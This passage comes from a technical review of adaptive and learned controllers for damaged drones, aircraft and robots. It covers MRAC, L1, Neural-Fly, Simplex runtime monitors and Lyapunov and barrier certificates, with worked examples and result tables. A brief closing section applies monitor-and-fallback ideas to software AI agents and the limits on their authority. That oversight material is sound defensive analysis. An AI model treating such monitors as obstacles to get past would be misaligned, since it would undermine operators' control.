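| 25% | 34% | 41% | 73% |
| 50% | 14% | 8% | 54% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% | 27% |

The adaptive loop helped most at losses of 25% and 50%, where it raised the landing rate by about 40 percentage points over the policy alone. Meta-learning did slightly better than the adaptive design, 88% to 82%, when the quadrotor's mass, size and inertia varied by up to 25%, but its training had included exactly those variations and no weak propellers.

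The 27% landing rate doesn't contradict the theorem that the error tends to zero, because the landing task had a deadline and the theorem doesn't limit how long convergence takes. The team also designed the adaptive loop from a linear model but tested it on a nonlinear one. In addition, a quadrotor is not stable by itself, so with limited commands the guarantee covers only some starting states.

The limits may have mattered a great deal. In the runs that Annaswamy and colleagues plot with a limit, no command could exceed 10 newtons. Their 1.2 kg quadrotor needs 2.9 newtons from each rotor to hover level without spinning, so a rotor that had lost 75% of its effectiveness would need a command of 11.8 newtons. If the same limit applied throughout, no gain could have restored normal flight after that loss.

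Even with a perfect inner loop, the damaged aircraft would have a policy that is optimal for the undamaged one. The researchers acknowledge this and leave to future work the design of a reference system that is both stable and optimal for the damaged aircraft.

### L1 added to a trained policy

In *Improving the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Policies with L1 Adaptive Control*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2021) feed the policy the real state, then add a correction to the policy's command. L1's usual predictor and filter produce the correction, and the predictor is a model of the undamaged machine. The controller estimates the missing or extra force by dividing the prediction error by roughly the time since the last measurement.

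Suppose the policy for the example plant is the fixed gain u = −1.5x. On its own, this policy fails when L is below one third. If the estimate is exact and the filter has bandwidth K, the corrected plant is stable whenever K is greater than 1/L − 3, so K = 10 keeps it stable down to an L of about 0.08. The final command is the policy's command divided by L, which exactly compensates for the weaker actuator.

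The guarantee is narrower than this example suggests. Cheng and colleagues prove that the estimate's error is bounded and that faster sampling can make it as small as desired. Their proof assumes that the state and the command stay within known limits, so it cannot show that they do. They do not prove that the whole loop is stable with a neural policy.

They tested the method on a Pendubot, a two-link arm with a motor only at its base, which has to swing up and balance upright. They trained one policy with an algorithm called soft actor-critic on a fixed simulation and another on simulations with varied masses and control effectiveness. The table gives results on the real machine.

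| Change to the machine | Policy from fixed simulation | The same with L1 | Policy from varied simulations | The same with L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the control effectiveness | Failed | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| 60% effectiveness and 90 g added | Failed | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Half the effectiveness and 450 g added | Failed | Failed | Failed | Succeeded |
| Pull from a rubber band | Failed | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |

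A third policy, trained with a different algorithm, failed all four tests alone and passed all four with L1. Each result is a single pass-or-fail verdict with no trial count, and the machines were altered for the whole test rather than damaged mid-swing.

The failure with 450 grams shows a limit of the method. Mass on the second link produces forces that the motor at the base cannot cancel directly, and L1 ignores that part of its estimate. Training on varied masses helped the policy handle these forces, so the combination succeeded where each method alone had failed. However, the policy trained in varied simulations already used high gains, so combining it with L1 on the unaltered machine required the team to reduce the filter's bandwidth from 150 to 100 to prevent large vibrations.

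In simulation, the same approach brought a quadrotor with two weakened propellers close to its ideal path. It helped less in wind, because a quadrotor cannot push sideways without tilting first. The tests did not include the total loss of a rotor.

### Learning the aircraft's model in flight

NASA's Learn-to-Fly project set out to replace much of the wind-tunnel and computer modelling of a new aircraft with learning in flight. The aircraft starts with a model of its own aerodynamics that may be badly wrong, and improves it while flying. A damaged aircraft is in a similar position, since its old model has suddenly become inaccurate. Snyder, Zhao and Hovakimyan's *L1 Adaptive Control with Switched Reference Models* describes how L1 keeps the aircraft stable while it learns.

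Software adds small oscillations to the control surface commands, using a different pattern for each surface so that it can tell their effects apart. It then selects the candidate formulas that best explain the measured forces. A dynamic inversion controller receives the resulting model five times a second. L1 corrects for the difference between that model and the aircraft's measured response.

Learning and control partly conflict here. In simulations, the modelling software had trouble identifying the aircraft's dynamics when the controller rejected disturbances too well, because the controller also suppressed the oscillations added to help the software learn.

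Each new model also changes the reference model. Switching between stable models can cause instability, so the theorem requires a minimum time between switches. Suppose a switch can double the Lyapunov function, which otherwise decays at 3.5 per second. The function then takes about 0.2 seconds to return to its old value, so switches must be at least that far apart. Under this condition, the aircraft stays within a calculable distance of an ideal controller that is given the true disturbances. Faster sampling reduces the distance. The proof covers time-varying disturbances that the commands can cancel, but it doesn't include actuator limits.

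NASA flew the system on the E1, a small uncrewed aircraft. Hidden software made the aircraft unstable in pitch by moving the left elevator in response to the angle of attack. The controller could neither command that elevator nor measure its position. With the larger of two instabilities, a pilot on the ground could barely control the aircraft, even with the stick at or near its stops. The automatic system oscillated in pitch a couple of times, then settled and flew to its waypoints. It also coped with a failure in roll, although the software made the aircraft neutrally stable, not unstable as planned.

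For the first few seconds, the inversion controller used the model of a stable aircraft. Snyder and colleagues consider L1 critical during that time, and its commands did shrink once the model improved. But all the destabilized flights used both L1 and the updated model, so the contribution of each can't be separated. The researchers also acknowledge that tracking was worse than their theorem guarantees, probably because the wrong initial model created errors that violated the theorem's assumptions.

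The aircraft was not lost in any of the five reported flights. Each time, a pilot landed it in the stable configuration, so these flights provide no evidence about landing an unstable aircraft.

### Learned features with adapted coefficients

Adapting a whole neural network in flight is slow and hard to analyse. In *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds* (2022), O'Connell, Shi and colleagues instead trained a network before flight to turn the drone's motion into a few numbers, called features. In flight, the controller estimates the wind's force as a weighted sum of these features and changes only those weights.

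An unknown force can be added to the example plant to show why a proof is possible:

x' = x + 2u + f, with f = aφ(x)

Here φ is a single learned feature and a is its unknown coefficient. If the target is x = 0, the controller can use u = −1.5x − ½âφ(x), where â is its estimate of a. This gives x' = −2x − (â − a)φ. With the law â' = gxφ and V = ½x² + (â − a)²/(2g), we get V' = −2x². The feature can be arbitrarily complicated because the unknown a only multiplies it.

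Neural-Fly's more elaborate law uses the error in the predicted force as well as the tracking error, and it includes a leak. Even without persistent excitation, the error shrinks exponentially to a bounded range whose size depends on how well the features can represent the force. Stability follows from the adaptive law, and training affects how small the remaining error is. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) likewise states that stability "does not follow from low prediction loss alone".

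The training data came from 12 minutes of flight in six steady winds of up to 6.1 metres per second. Training penalised features from which a second network could predict the wind, so that information about the wind would end up in the weights. The team then flew a 2.6 kg quadrotor around a figure eight in a wind tunnel. The table gives the average position error in centimetres.

| Controller | Wind of 4.2 m/s | Wind of 12.1 m/s | Varying wind |
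|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional nonlinear | 9.9 | 21.6 | 28.2 |
| L1 | 5.2 | 21.3 | 11.6 |
| Neural-Fly's law with a constant feature | 5.7 | 11.2 | 12.1 |
| Features learned on a different drone | 4.4 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| Features learned on the same drone | 3.7 | 8.7 | 6.9 |

Comparing the learned features with a constant feature shows how much learning added. In the strongest wind, most of the improvement over L1 came from the adaptive law, and the learned features reduced the remaining error by about a fifth. In varying wind, they reduced it by more than two fifths. Neither wind condition was in the training data, and all the tests used an undamaged drone.

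### Forces that the features cannot represent

Suppose damage pushes the example plant with a constant force of 1 and the only feature is φ(x) = x. At x = 0 the feature is zero, so no coefficient can produce the opposing force. Under the simple law, the parameter drifts again: â grows forever, roughly as the cube root of time, while x slowly approaches zero. A leak of 0.1 at g = 1 stops the drift, but x then settles at about 0.33 instead of zero. More generally, a force that the features cannot represent acts like the unknown disturbance in the first MRAC example. With a leak the error stays bounded, but the bound grows with the part of the damage that the features cannot represent.

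A motor failure causes a different problem, because the missing force depends on the command itself. Neural-Fly deals with such forces by using the previous command to calculate the next one. If the desired force is τ and the motor's effectiveness is L, the calculation for the example plant is

new u = τ/2 + (1 − L) × previous u

At L = 0.25, the command needs 16 steps to come within 1% of its final value, or about a third of a second at Neural-Fly's 50 updates a second. At L = 0, the command grows by the same amount at every step and never settles.

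In *Learning-based Minimally-Sensed Fault-Tolerant Adaptive Flight Control*, O'Connell, Cho and colleagues estimate each motor's effectiveness separately from the aerodynamic forces. Several combinations of weak motors may produce the same motion, so the estimator adds a penalty proportional to the total loss of effectiveness, which favours estimates with few failed motors. It treats a motor as dead if its estimated effectiveness is below one threshold and as healthy if it is above a second, higher threshold. The controller then redistributes the work among the remaining motors.

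In flight, the system identified the failed motor and redistributed control in under one second without measuring motor speeds. The paper also reports 48% less tracking error than the baseline. According to Caltech's *Virtual Sensors Help Aerial Vehicles Stay Aloft When Rotors Fail*, the team has mainly tested the method on its own aircraft, including a flying ambulance. These aircraft have more motors than they need to fly. The quadrotor in the earlier calculation was upside down 0.4 seconds after losing a rotor, so it could not rely on a diagnosis that takes most of a second.

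The stability theorem also depends on the spare motors, because it assumes that the working motors can still produce every force and torque the controller commands, which three rotors cannot do. It also assumes that effectiveness changes at a limited rate. An instant failure breaks that assumption, although the proof can be restarted afterwards, as in MRAC. O'Connell and colleagues add that the exact conditions for one of the bounds they need are difficult to write out, so the proof is less complete than the one for a fixed set of features.

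### Choosing manoeuvres that reveal the damage

All of these controllers learn from whatever motion happens to occur or from a preset test signal. Schrum and Gombolay (2019), in *When Your Robot Breaks*, proposed that a damaged aircraft should choose its manoeuvres partly for what they would reveal. Their controller normally uses model predictive control. When predictions and measurements disagree by more than a threshold, it switches to choosing commands that maximise

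information gained + λ × probability of returning to safe flight

Information here means how much the planned commands and predicted states differ from those already tried. A small neural network learns the change in the aircraft's dynamics, which takes less data than learning the dynamics from scratch. Once the new model is good enough, predictive control resumes using that model.

The researchers simulated a Boeing 747 that had lost a third of its left wing, its whole vertical tail or the use of its ailerons. After the wing damage, the controller detected a fault within 0.1 seconds, learned a new model in another 5 seconds and regained stable flight after about 10. When it didn't choose its manoeuvres deliberately, it lost control before learning the model. The target speed was 50 metres per second, well below a real 747's landing speed, so the result is better evidence that the learning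 method works than that a damaged airliner would survive.

Schrum and Gombolay write that they cannot readily prove Lyapunov stability. They instead give a probability of returning to safe flight, which averaged 95% in one set of simulations. The controller calculates this probability from the model it is still learning, and assumes that the model's errors follow a normal distribution with a known spread. The model and this assumption are both least reliable immediately after the damage, when the controller has to choose its first manoeuvre. They proposed a hardware test in which a small aircraft would drop part of its wing, but did not carry it out.

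A newer design uses a similar trigger without the deliberate exploration. *An integrated interpretable control effectiveness learning and nonlinear control allocation methodology* (2026) describes a learned model of what each control surface does. When the rudder stuck, the gap between the model's predictions and the measured accelerations grew past a threshold. The controller then updated the model and shifted control to the other surfaces, and tracking recovered after a short transient.

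### Recent tests

Putting a learned correction around a proved law can also make it worse. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) added a learned policy to a classical adaptive law for a simulated robot with a varying payload. A filter, called a shield, changed the combined command whenever a learned Lyapunov function would otherwise fall too slowly. The required change is roughly the shortfall in the rate of decrease divided by the function's slope with respect to the command. If the shortfall is 0.05 and the slope is 0.01, the shield adds about 5 units of torque.

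With payloads below 0.2 kg, the slope was sometimes close to zero, and the shield's large corrections contributed to temporary instability with errors of around 10 radians. Above 0.8 kg, tracking was 20 to 40% worse than with the adaptive law alone. A software error had stopped training early, so a longer run might have improved the results for heavy payloads. The proof for the original adaptive law did not cover that law with a learned correction added, and the learned Lyapunov function could not replace that proof.

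*L1-MPPI* (2026) added L1 to a predictive controller that compares many randomly sampled commands. In hardware tests, the drone reached 13.5 metres per second. L1 compensated for a payload that raised the drone's mass by 35%, but increased the position error by about 7% when the drone was unchanged. A payload is a much milder test than damage, because every actuator still works and the extra mass is there from take-off.

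There seems to be no published hardware test from 2025 or 2026 of any of these combined designs under sudden damage. Caltech's earlier flights with failed motors come closest, but those aircraft could fly normally on their remaining motors.

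## Which guarantees a learned agent could inherit

Most learned policies run without a proved adaptive law around them, so any guarantee has to come from analysing the policy or adding protections to it. Emami and colleagues describe early flight controllers that consisted of a single neural network. Some coped with severe disturbances, but nobody could analyse their stability mathematically. Researchers can now analyse the stability of small networks if they know the machine's equations, but damage changes those equations.

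The guarantees an engineer can prove also depend on how the policy adapts during operation. A policy with fixed weights and no memory always gives the same command for the same measurement. A fixed-weight policy that also receives recent history, as many fault-tolerant walking policies do, can respond differently once that history reveals a fault. A policy that keeps learning changes its weights during operation, much as MRAC changes its gains.

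A single artificial neuron is enough of a network to work through by hand. Suppose it controls the example plant, x' = x + 2Lu, with

u = −tanh(3x)

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so the command never exceeds the actuator's limit of 1.

### Bounded signals and convergence

MRAC's proof of boundedness holds only if ideal gains exist and the plant's equation is complete. The counterpart to this guarantee for a fixed policy is a set of states that the plant never leaves. With the neuron as the policy, the plant follows x' = x − 2L tanh(3x), and the set is easy to calculate.

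| L | Largest x from which the neuron recovers | Largest x from which any allowed command recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Just under 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.5 |
| 0.15 | None | 0.3 |

The neuron is close to the best possible controller until L approaches one sixth, where it stops working. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) builds the same tanh limit into larger networks. This limit bounds the command regardless of how training turns out, but it doesn't bound the state of an unstable plant.

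If the policy has memory, the set must include that memory, because the same x may be safe after one history and unsafe after another. If the weights change, the set must include them too, and a check made before an update does not cover the updated policy. Projection could cap the weights, but an engineer would still have to show that the learning rule never reaches a harmful combination within the caps.

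In MRAC, convergence to a reference depends on the matching condition. For learned policies, a similar guarantee comes from contraction, which means that any two trajectories of the controlled machine get closer together over time, so a machine that starts away from its planned path converges to it. In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) trained a neural controller for a quadrotor with ten states and verified contraction throughout a region of those states. Training took less than ten minutes. For machines whose equations have a suitable structure, their method can follow any trajectory the machine can physically fly. This feasibility requirement plays the role of the matching condition, and a stopped rotor rules out many trajectories that were possible before.

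A policy without memory also can't remove the error caused by an unknown constant push. With a push of 0.05 added to x', the neuron holds the healthy plant at x = 0.01 but the damaged one, with L = 0.25, at 0.11. With a push above about 0.07, the damaged plant has no resting point under this policy and x grows without limit, although the actuator could resist pushes of up to 0.5. A controller that accumulates error over time would keep increasing its command until the error was gone.

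### Transients and delay

To bound MRAC's transient, an engineer must assume a worst case for the damage. The same is true for a learned policy. The engineer lists the possible failures and calculates a set that contains every state the plant could reach after any of them.

*Mode-Prefix-Based Control of Switched Linear Systems with Applications to Fault Tolerance* (2025) does this for controllers that are not neural networks, and its results show that memory helps. In one example where a sensor fails at the worst possible moment, every simulated trajectory stays within the calculated limit when the controller uses past measurements, but at least one exceeds it when the controller ignores them. The amount of computation becomes very large as the list of failures grows, so the method is unlikely to cover every combination of weakened joints in a walking robot.

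MRAC's proof assumes no delay. For small deviations, the neuron acts like a fixed gain of −3, and the healthy plant then tolerates a delay of 0.24 seconds. Suppose a policy with memory divides its command by its estimate of L. If L is 0.25 and the estimate is correct, the tolerance is still 0.24 seconds. If the policy wrongly estimates L = 0.25 for a healthy plant, its commands are four times too strong and the tolerance falls to 0.06 seconds. A delay test for such a policy should therefore include false diagnoses as well as real faults.

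Engineers can measure how much delay a controller tolerates by adding delay until the machine oscillates, as NASA did with its model airliner. They can also enforce a time limit on each command. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) balanced an inverted pendulum with a network of 128 hidden neurons that had to supply a command every 4 milliseconds. Over 10,000 samples, the round trip through the network took 0.29 to 3.98 milliseconds, with the slowest just within the limit. If no new command arrives in time, a monitor switches to a simpler controller. This limits how old a command can be, but it doesn't establish how much delay the network could tolerate.

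### Identifying what changed

An adaptive controller needs persistent excitation to identify its parameters. A walking policy's fault estimator has no comparable condition, only a success rate on simulated faults. If the network's weights are updated during use, they can settle at values that give good performance even though the fault has not been correctly identified, as the gains in model reference adaptive control (MRAC) can.

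An interval that is certain to contain the true value is a more useful guarantee. Daş, van Wijk and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions*, require one for each unknown parameter. With the estimator they use, the largest possible error ρ shrinks according to

ρ(t) = ρ(0) exp(−γ∫χ² dt)

where γ sets the speed of learning and χ measures how informative the data are. If the machine barely moves, χ is close to zero and the interval stays wide, but it still contains the true value. Excitation is needed only to narrow it. The formula does assume that the measurements fit the model exactly and that the parameters are constant, so a sudden failure can leave the true value outside the interval.

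### Limits on authority

Some protections work without any analysis of the network. The simplest is to limit the commands it can give. Nesti and colleagues also tested a rover steered by a neural network, with a LiDAR to measure the distance to obstacles. As an obstacle came closer, separate software capped the rover's speed at 1.5 metres per second, then lowered the cap to 1, and finally stopped the rover until a person allowed it to continue.

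To test the caps, the researchers replaced the network's output with a constant command close to the rover's top speed of 3 metres per second and pointed the rover at a wall. The rover stopped in time. They also doubled the network's output to imitate a cyber-attack. The rover weaved and triggered the speed caps, but it finished the course without hitting anything.

The researchers chose the caps by experiment because the wheels slipped on the corridor floor. Damage could make those caps wrong. A rover moving at 1.5 metres per second that brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs 0.56 metres to stop. If damage halves its braking, it needs 1.1 metres.

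Stopping is also safer for a rover than for an aircraft. If the command to the example plant is capped at 0.5, the damaged plant can recover only from |x| below 0.25, half its previous range. A cap that protects an intact machine from its controller may therefore remove control authority that the machine needs after damage. The Space Launch System's gain limiter involves the same compromise.

### A monitor with a proved backup

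The Simplex design lets a learned policy control the machine as long as a simpler, proved backup controller could still bring it back to safety. The policy proposes a command, and a monitor predicts the state that would follow. If the backup could recover from that state, the command goes to the actuators. Otherwise the backup takes over until the machine is well inside its safe region.

*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) gives the conditions under which a design of this kind stays safe. The machine must start in the set of states that the backup can keep safe. The monitor must reject every command that fails its test, and the backup's own commands must always pass. Each permitted command then leaves the machine inside the set, so the same argument applies at the next step. The argument doesn't depend on the network's size, or on whether it has memory or changes its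 weights.

For the pendulum, Nesti and colleagues approximated the backup's recoverable states by an ellipsoid, xᵀPx < 1, where x now contains two angles and two speeds. The backup takes over when xᵀPx reaches 1 and returns control when it falls below 0.1. To check the ellipsoid, they simulated recovery from points on its boundary with the model's parameters changed by 5%, and found no failures. Damage that removes three quarters of an actuator's effectiveness is far outside that test. To save time, they also checked whether the current state was inside the ellipsoid instead of the predicted one, although they acknowledge that a guarantee needs the prediction.

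*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich et al., 2026) calculates the backup's safe region for a wheeled robot that must stay within 1 metre of its path. The calculation first finds a small region around the path in which the backup is guaranteed to converge. It then divides all other states into cells and calculates bounds on every trajectory from each cell. A cell counts as safe if all its trajectories stay within 1 metre of the path and reach the small region within 3.5 seconds. This took about 100 minutes for each version of the backup. While driving, the robot only looks up its predicted cell, and the average decision took 0.028 milliseconds.

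The team created a fault by reversing the main controller's steering. They ran 1,000 trials in each of four settings, using simulations based on the same equations as the proof, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres. The monitor looked only one control step (0.05 seconds) ahead. The table shows the results for circular paths in a more realistic simulator and on the real robot.

| How far ahead the monitor looked | Largest deviation, simulator with wheel slip | Largest deviation, real robot | Safety violations on the real robot |
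|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 3.28 m | 11.44 m | 27 in 48 interventions |
| 0.25 seconds | 1.22 m | 2.31 m | 36 in 58 |
| 0.5 seconds | 0.81 m | 1.11 m | 3 in 129 |
| 0.75 seconds | 0.47 m | 0.68 m | 0 in 70 |

The real robot had wheel slip, actuator delay and limited acceleration, which the equations left out. Having the monitor look further ahead restored safety, but the team chose how far by trial, so the proof does not cover that choice. Jäger and colleagues suggest adding the missing effects to the offline calculation instead. In a final test, the monitor looked 0.6 seconds ahead while a neural network, trained to imitate a human driver, steered around an urban track. In three runs the robot strayed at most 0.41 metres, with about one brief intervention per run.

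These tests all used an intact robot, and the team injected faults only into the main controller. They are good evidence that Simplex can contain a bad controller if the monitor predicts far enough ahead, but damage to the machine also affects the backup controller. For the healthy example plant, a monitor might intervene at x = 1.9, just inside the recoverable set. If L drops to 0.25 while x is 1, the plant is already unrecoverable, but the monitor won't intervene until x reaches 1.9.

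*Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of fault tolerance in computer-controlled physical systems, draws the same distinction. In the BFT++ design it describes, the backup receives every input slightly later than the main controller. If an input crashes the main controller, the backup can discard that input and take over while inertia carries the machine through the gap in control. A worn actuator instead requires a controller that adapts.

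The backup can be adaptive. *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) describes L1-Simplex, which uses an L1 adaptive controller as the backup, and RSimplex, which uses a fault-tolerant controller that can handle nonlinear errors in the model. An adaptive backup is probably the most direct way for a learned policy to benefit from an adaptive control proof, because the proof only has to cover the backup. The monitor must still identify the states from which the adaptive backup can recover after damage.

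*Physical AI* adds that a checker must act in time and must not fail for the same reasons as the controller it checks. A low supply voltage, for example, can cause errors in otherwise isolated components. A collision that breaks a shared sensor could likewise disable both the controller and its checker.

Even a correct monitor may give little information about the task. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) points out that these filters usually test whether a backup manoeuvre is possible, not whether the main policy can safely continue. That test may be enough for a damaged aircraft whose backup is an emergency landing.

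### Certificates checked by computer

The network itself can sometimes be proved stable. Li and colleagues train two networks together, a controller and its Lyapunov function V. The first stage of training estimates which states the controller can recover from and takes examples from inside and outside that region. The second stage searches for states where V fails to fall and retrains both networks on them.

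The search can miss counterexamples, so a program called α,β-CROWN then calculates bounds on V' that hold for whole regions of states. If the upper bound is negative, V falls everywhere in the region. The check leaves out a small area around the target, where V may not fall. Li and colleagues report certified regions 5 to 150,000 times as large as those from earlier methods, and checks 40 to 10,000 times as fast as with dReal, an older program.

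Damage can invalidate such a certificate, as it does for the neuron. Let V = x². In the healthy plant, V falls for every x between 0 and almost 2, so the certificate is correct. At x = 1, for example, x' = −0.99. Cutting L to 0.25 raises x' to +0.50 at that point, so V rises. The certificate is now wrong for every x above 0.43, although neither the network nor V has changed.

A certificate can also rest on an approximate model even before damage. One problem in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) is to verify a neural controller for a quadrotor that moves in two dimensions. The team behind α,β-CROWN, which proposed the problem, replaced the quadrotor's equations with a small network trained to approximate them, so that verification programs do not have to handle the equations' sines and cosines. A proof therefore applies to the quadrotor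 itself only if someone also shows that the approximation error is too small to stop V from falling.

Recorded data can replace some knowledge of the equations. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) trains a controller from data and uses dReal to confirm its Lyapunov conditions throughout a chosen region. In simulation, the controller brought an iron ball to the desired height and held it there. After damage, the old data would no longer describe the machine accurately, so the controller would need new data and a new check.

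Large machines are harder to certify. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) notes that simple bounds often become useless over large regions and that programs such as dReal scale poorly. Harapanahalli and colleagues' method checks 2ⁿ corners for a machine with n states, or 1,024 for their quadrotor. A robot with 12 joints and a freely moving body has at least 36 states, so the same method would have to check at least 2³⁶ corners, or about 69 billion.

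Barrier certificates prove that a machine stays inside a safe set, but not that it converges. The designer chooses a function h that is positive inside the set and requires h' ≥ −αh, so that h can't fall below zero. To keep the example plant between −1 and 1, take h = 1 − x². At x = 1, the condition requires a command of −0.5 or lower in the healthy plant. A filter can apply that command whenever the policy's command would break the condition. With L = 0.25, the plant needs a command of −2 or lower.

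*Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) proves that a system can still be guaranteed to stay in its original safe set if errors in the applied command are small, but only in a larger set if the errors are larger. The example plant behaves similarly. Suppose the actuator has no limit, α is 10 and the policy keeps pushing outwards. After L falls to 0.25, the old filter lets x reach 1.58 instead of 1. If α is 6 or less, x grows without bound.

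### Updating the certificate after damage

An offline check that takes 100 minutes can't be repeated while a quadrotor is falling, so the controller must adjust a certificate prepared in advance. Daş and colleagues start with a backup controller and predict where it would take the machine over the next few moments. A state counts as safe if the predicted path avoids every hazard and ends in a region where the backup can keep the machine indefinitely.

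Their filter updates this prediction as it learns the machine's parameters. It also uses the interval for each parameter to calculate how far the true path could differ from the prediction, and adds that distance to every safety margin. It then chooses the permitted command closest to the one the policy proposed. Daş and colleagues prove that a machine that starts in the resulting safe set never reaches a hazard, even with limits on its commands and without persistent excitation. The theorem assumes that the unknown parameters are constant and lie within known bounds, and that the backup works for every value within those bounds.

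The simulated quadrotor moved in two dimensions and was about 59% heavier than its model, which also had small errors in five other parameters. It had to approach a wall without getting too close or too low. An ordinary backup filter, using the lighter model, intervened too late and let the quadrotor fall below its minimum height. The adaptive filter kept it safe. The extra mass reduced the acceleration from a given thrust by 37%, which resembles a drop in L from 1 to 0.63, but the quadrotor could still control every motion in the model.

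The error was also there from the start. Sudden damage is harder to handle, because learning the current value of L doesn't protect against its next value. If L could be anywhere in the interval from 0.25 to 1, the backup is certain to work only for |x| below 0.5. Once learning narrows that interval to between 0.9 and 1, the filter allows x to reach 1.8. If L drops to 0.25 when x is that high, no command can save the plant. To survive that drop, the controller would have to keep |x| below 0.5 even while the plant was healthy, giving up three quarters of its range.

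*Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) combines a policy that keeps learning in use with a backup controller that is also updated in use. The policy controls a four-legged robot until the state nears the edge of its safe set. The backup, a model-based controller, then takes over, updates a linear model from the latest sensor data and solves for new gains within the current limits. Once the backup has brought the robot back from the edge, the policy resumes control and learns from a record of the recovery.

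The safety theorem covers the model-based controller, so it holds whatever the policy's weights are. It assumes the error in the linear model stays below a set bound in a small region around the current state. The error may exceed this bound in rough conditions, so the software estimates it as the robot moves and adds a correction if it is too large.

After Mao and colleagues ran the policy on a real robot for 20 episodes of 15 seconds each, the robot walked safely with the backup switched off. With the backup on, it withstood kicks, sideways pushes, a load of about 4 pounds dropped on its back and random errors added to the policy's commands. The team also compared several controllers in a simulation with uneven ground and unexpected ice.

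| Controller | Result | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Policy with a fixed backup (Neural Simplex) | Collided | Did not finish |
| Policy with a fixed backup (runtime assurance) | Fell | Did not finish |
| Updated backup alone | Reached the goal | 55.5 seconds |
| Learning policy with updated backup | Reached the goal | 45.3 seconds |

The updated backup was safe on its own, and the learned policy made the trip about 18% faster. The table gives one outcome per controller, so it doesn't show how often each would fail. None of the disturbances weakened a motor. If a motor lost its torque, the linear model would be wrong about the effect of commands, and the theorem would apply only if that error stayed within the bound or the correction could remove it. With a dead motor, the correction may need torque that the robot no longer has.

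### Agents that act through software

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex for systems too complex to verify completely, but the paper is about physical machines. A learned agent that edits files or sends messages usually has no equation for how its surroundings respond, no continuously measured error and no known sign for the effect of an action. MRAC's theorem requires all three, so it does not apply.

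An operator can limit an agent's authority, for example by restricting which files it may change, without predicting what it will try to do. A fallback can also help if it can restore an earlier state, for example from a backup. But a Simplex monitor must determine before each action whether the fallback could still recover afterwards, and no fallback can recall a message that someone has already read.
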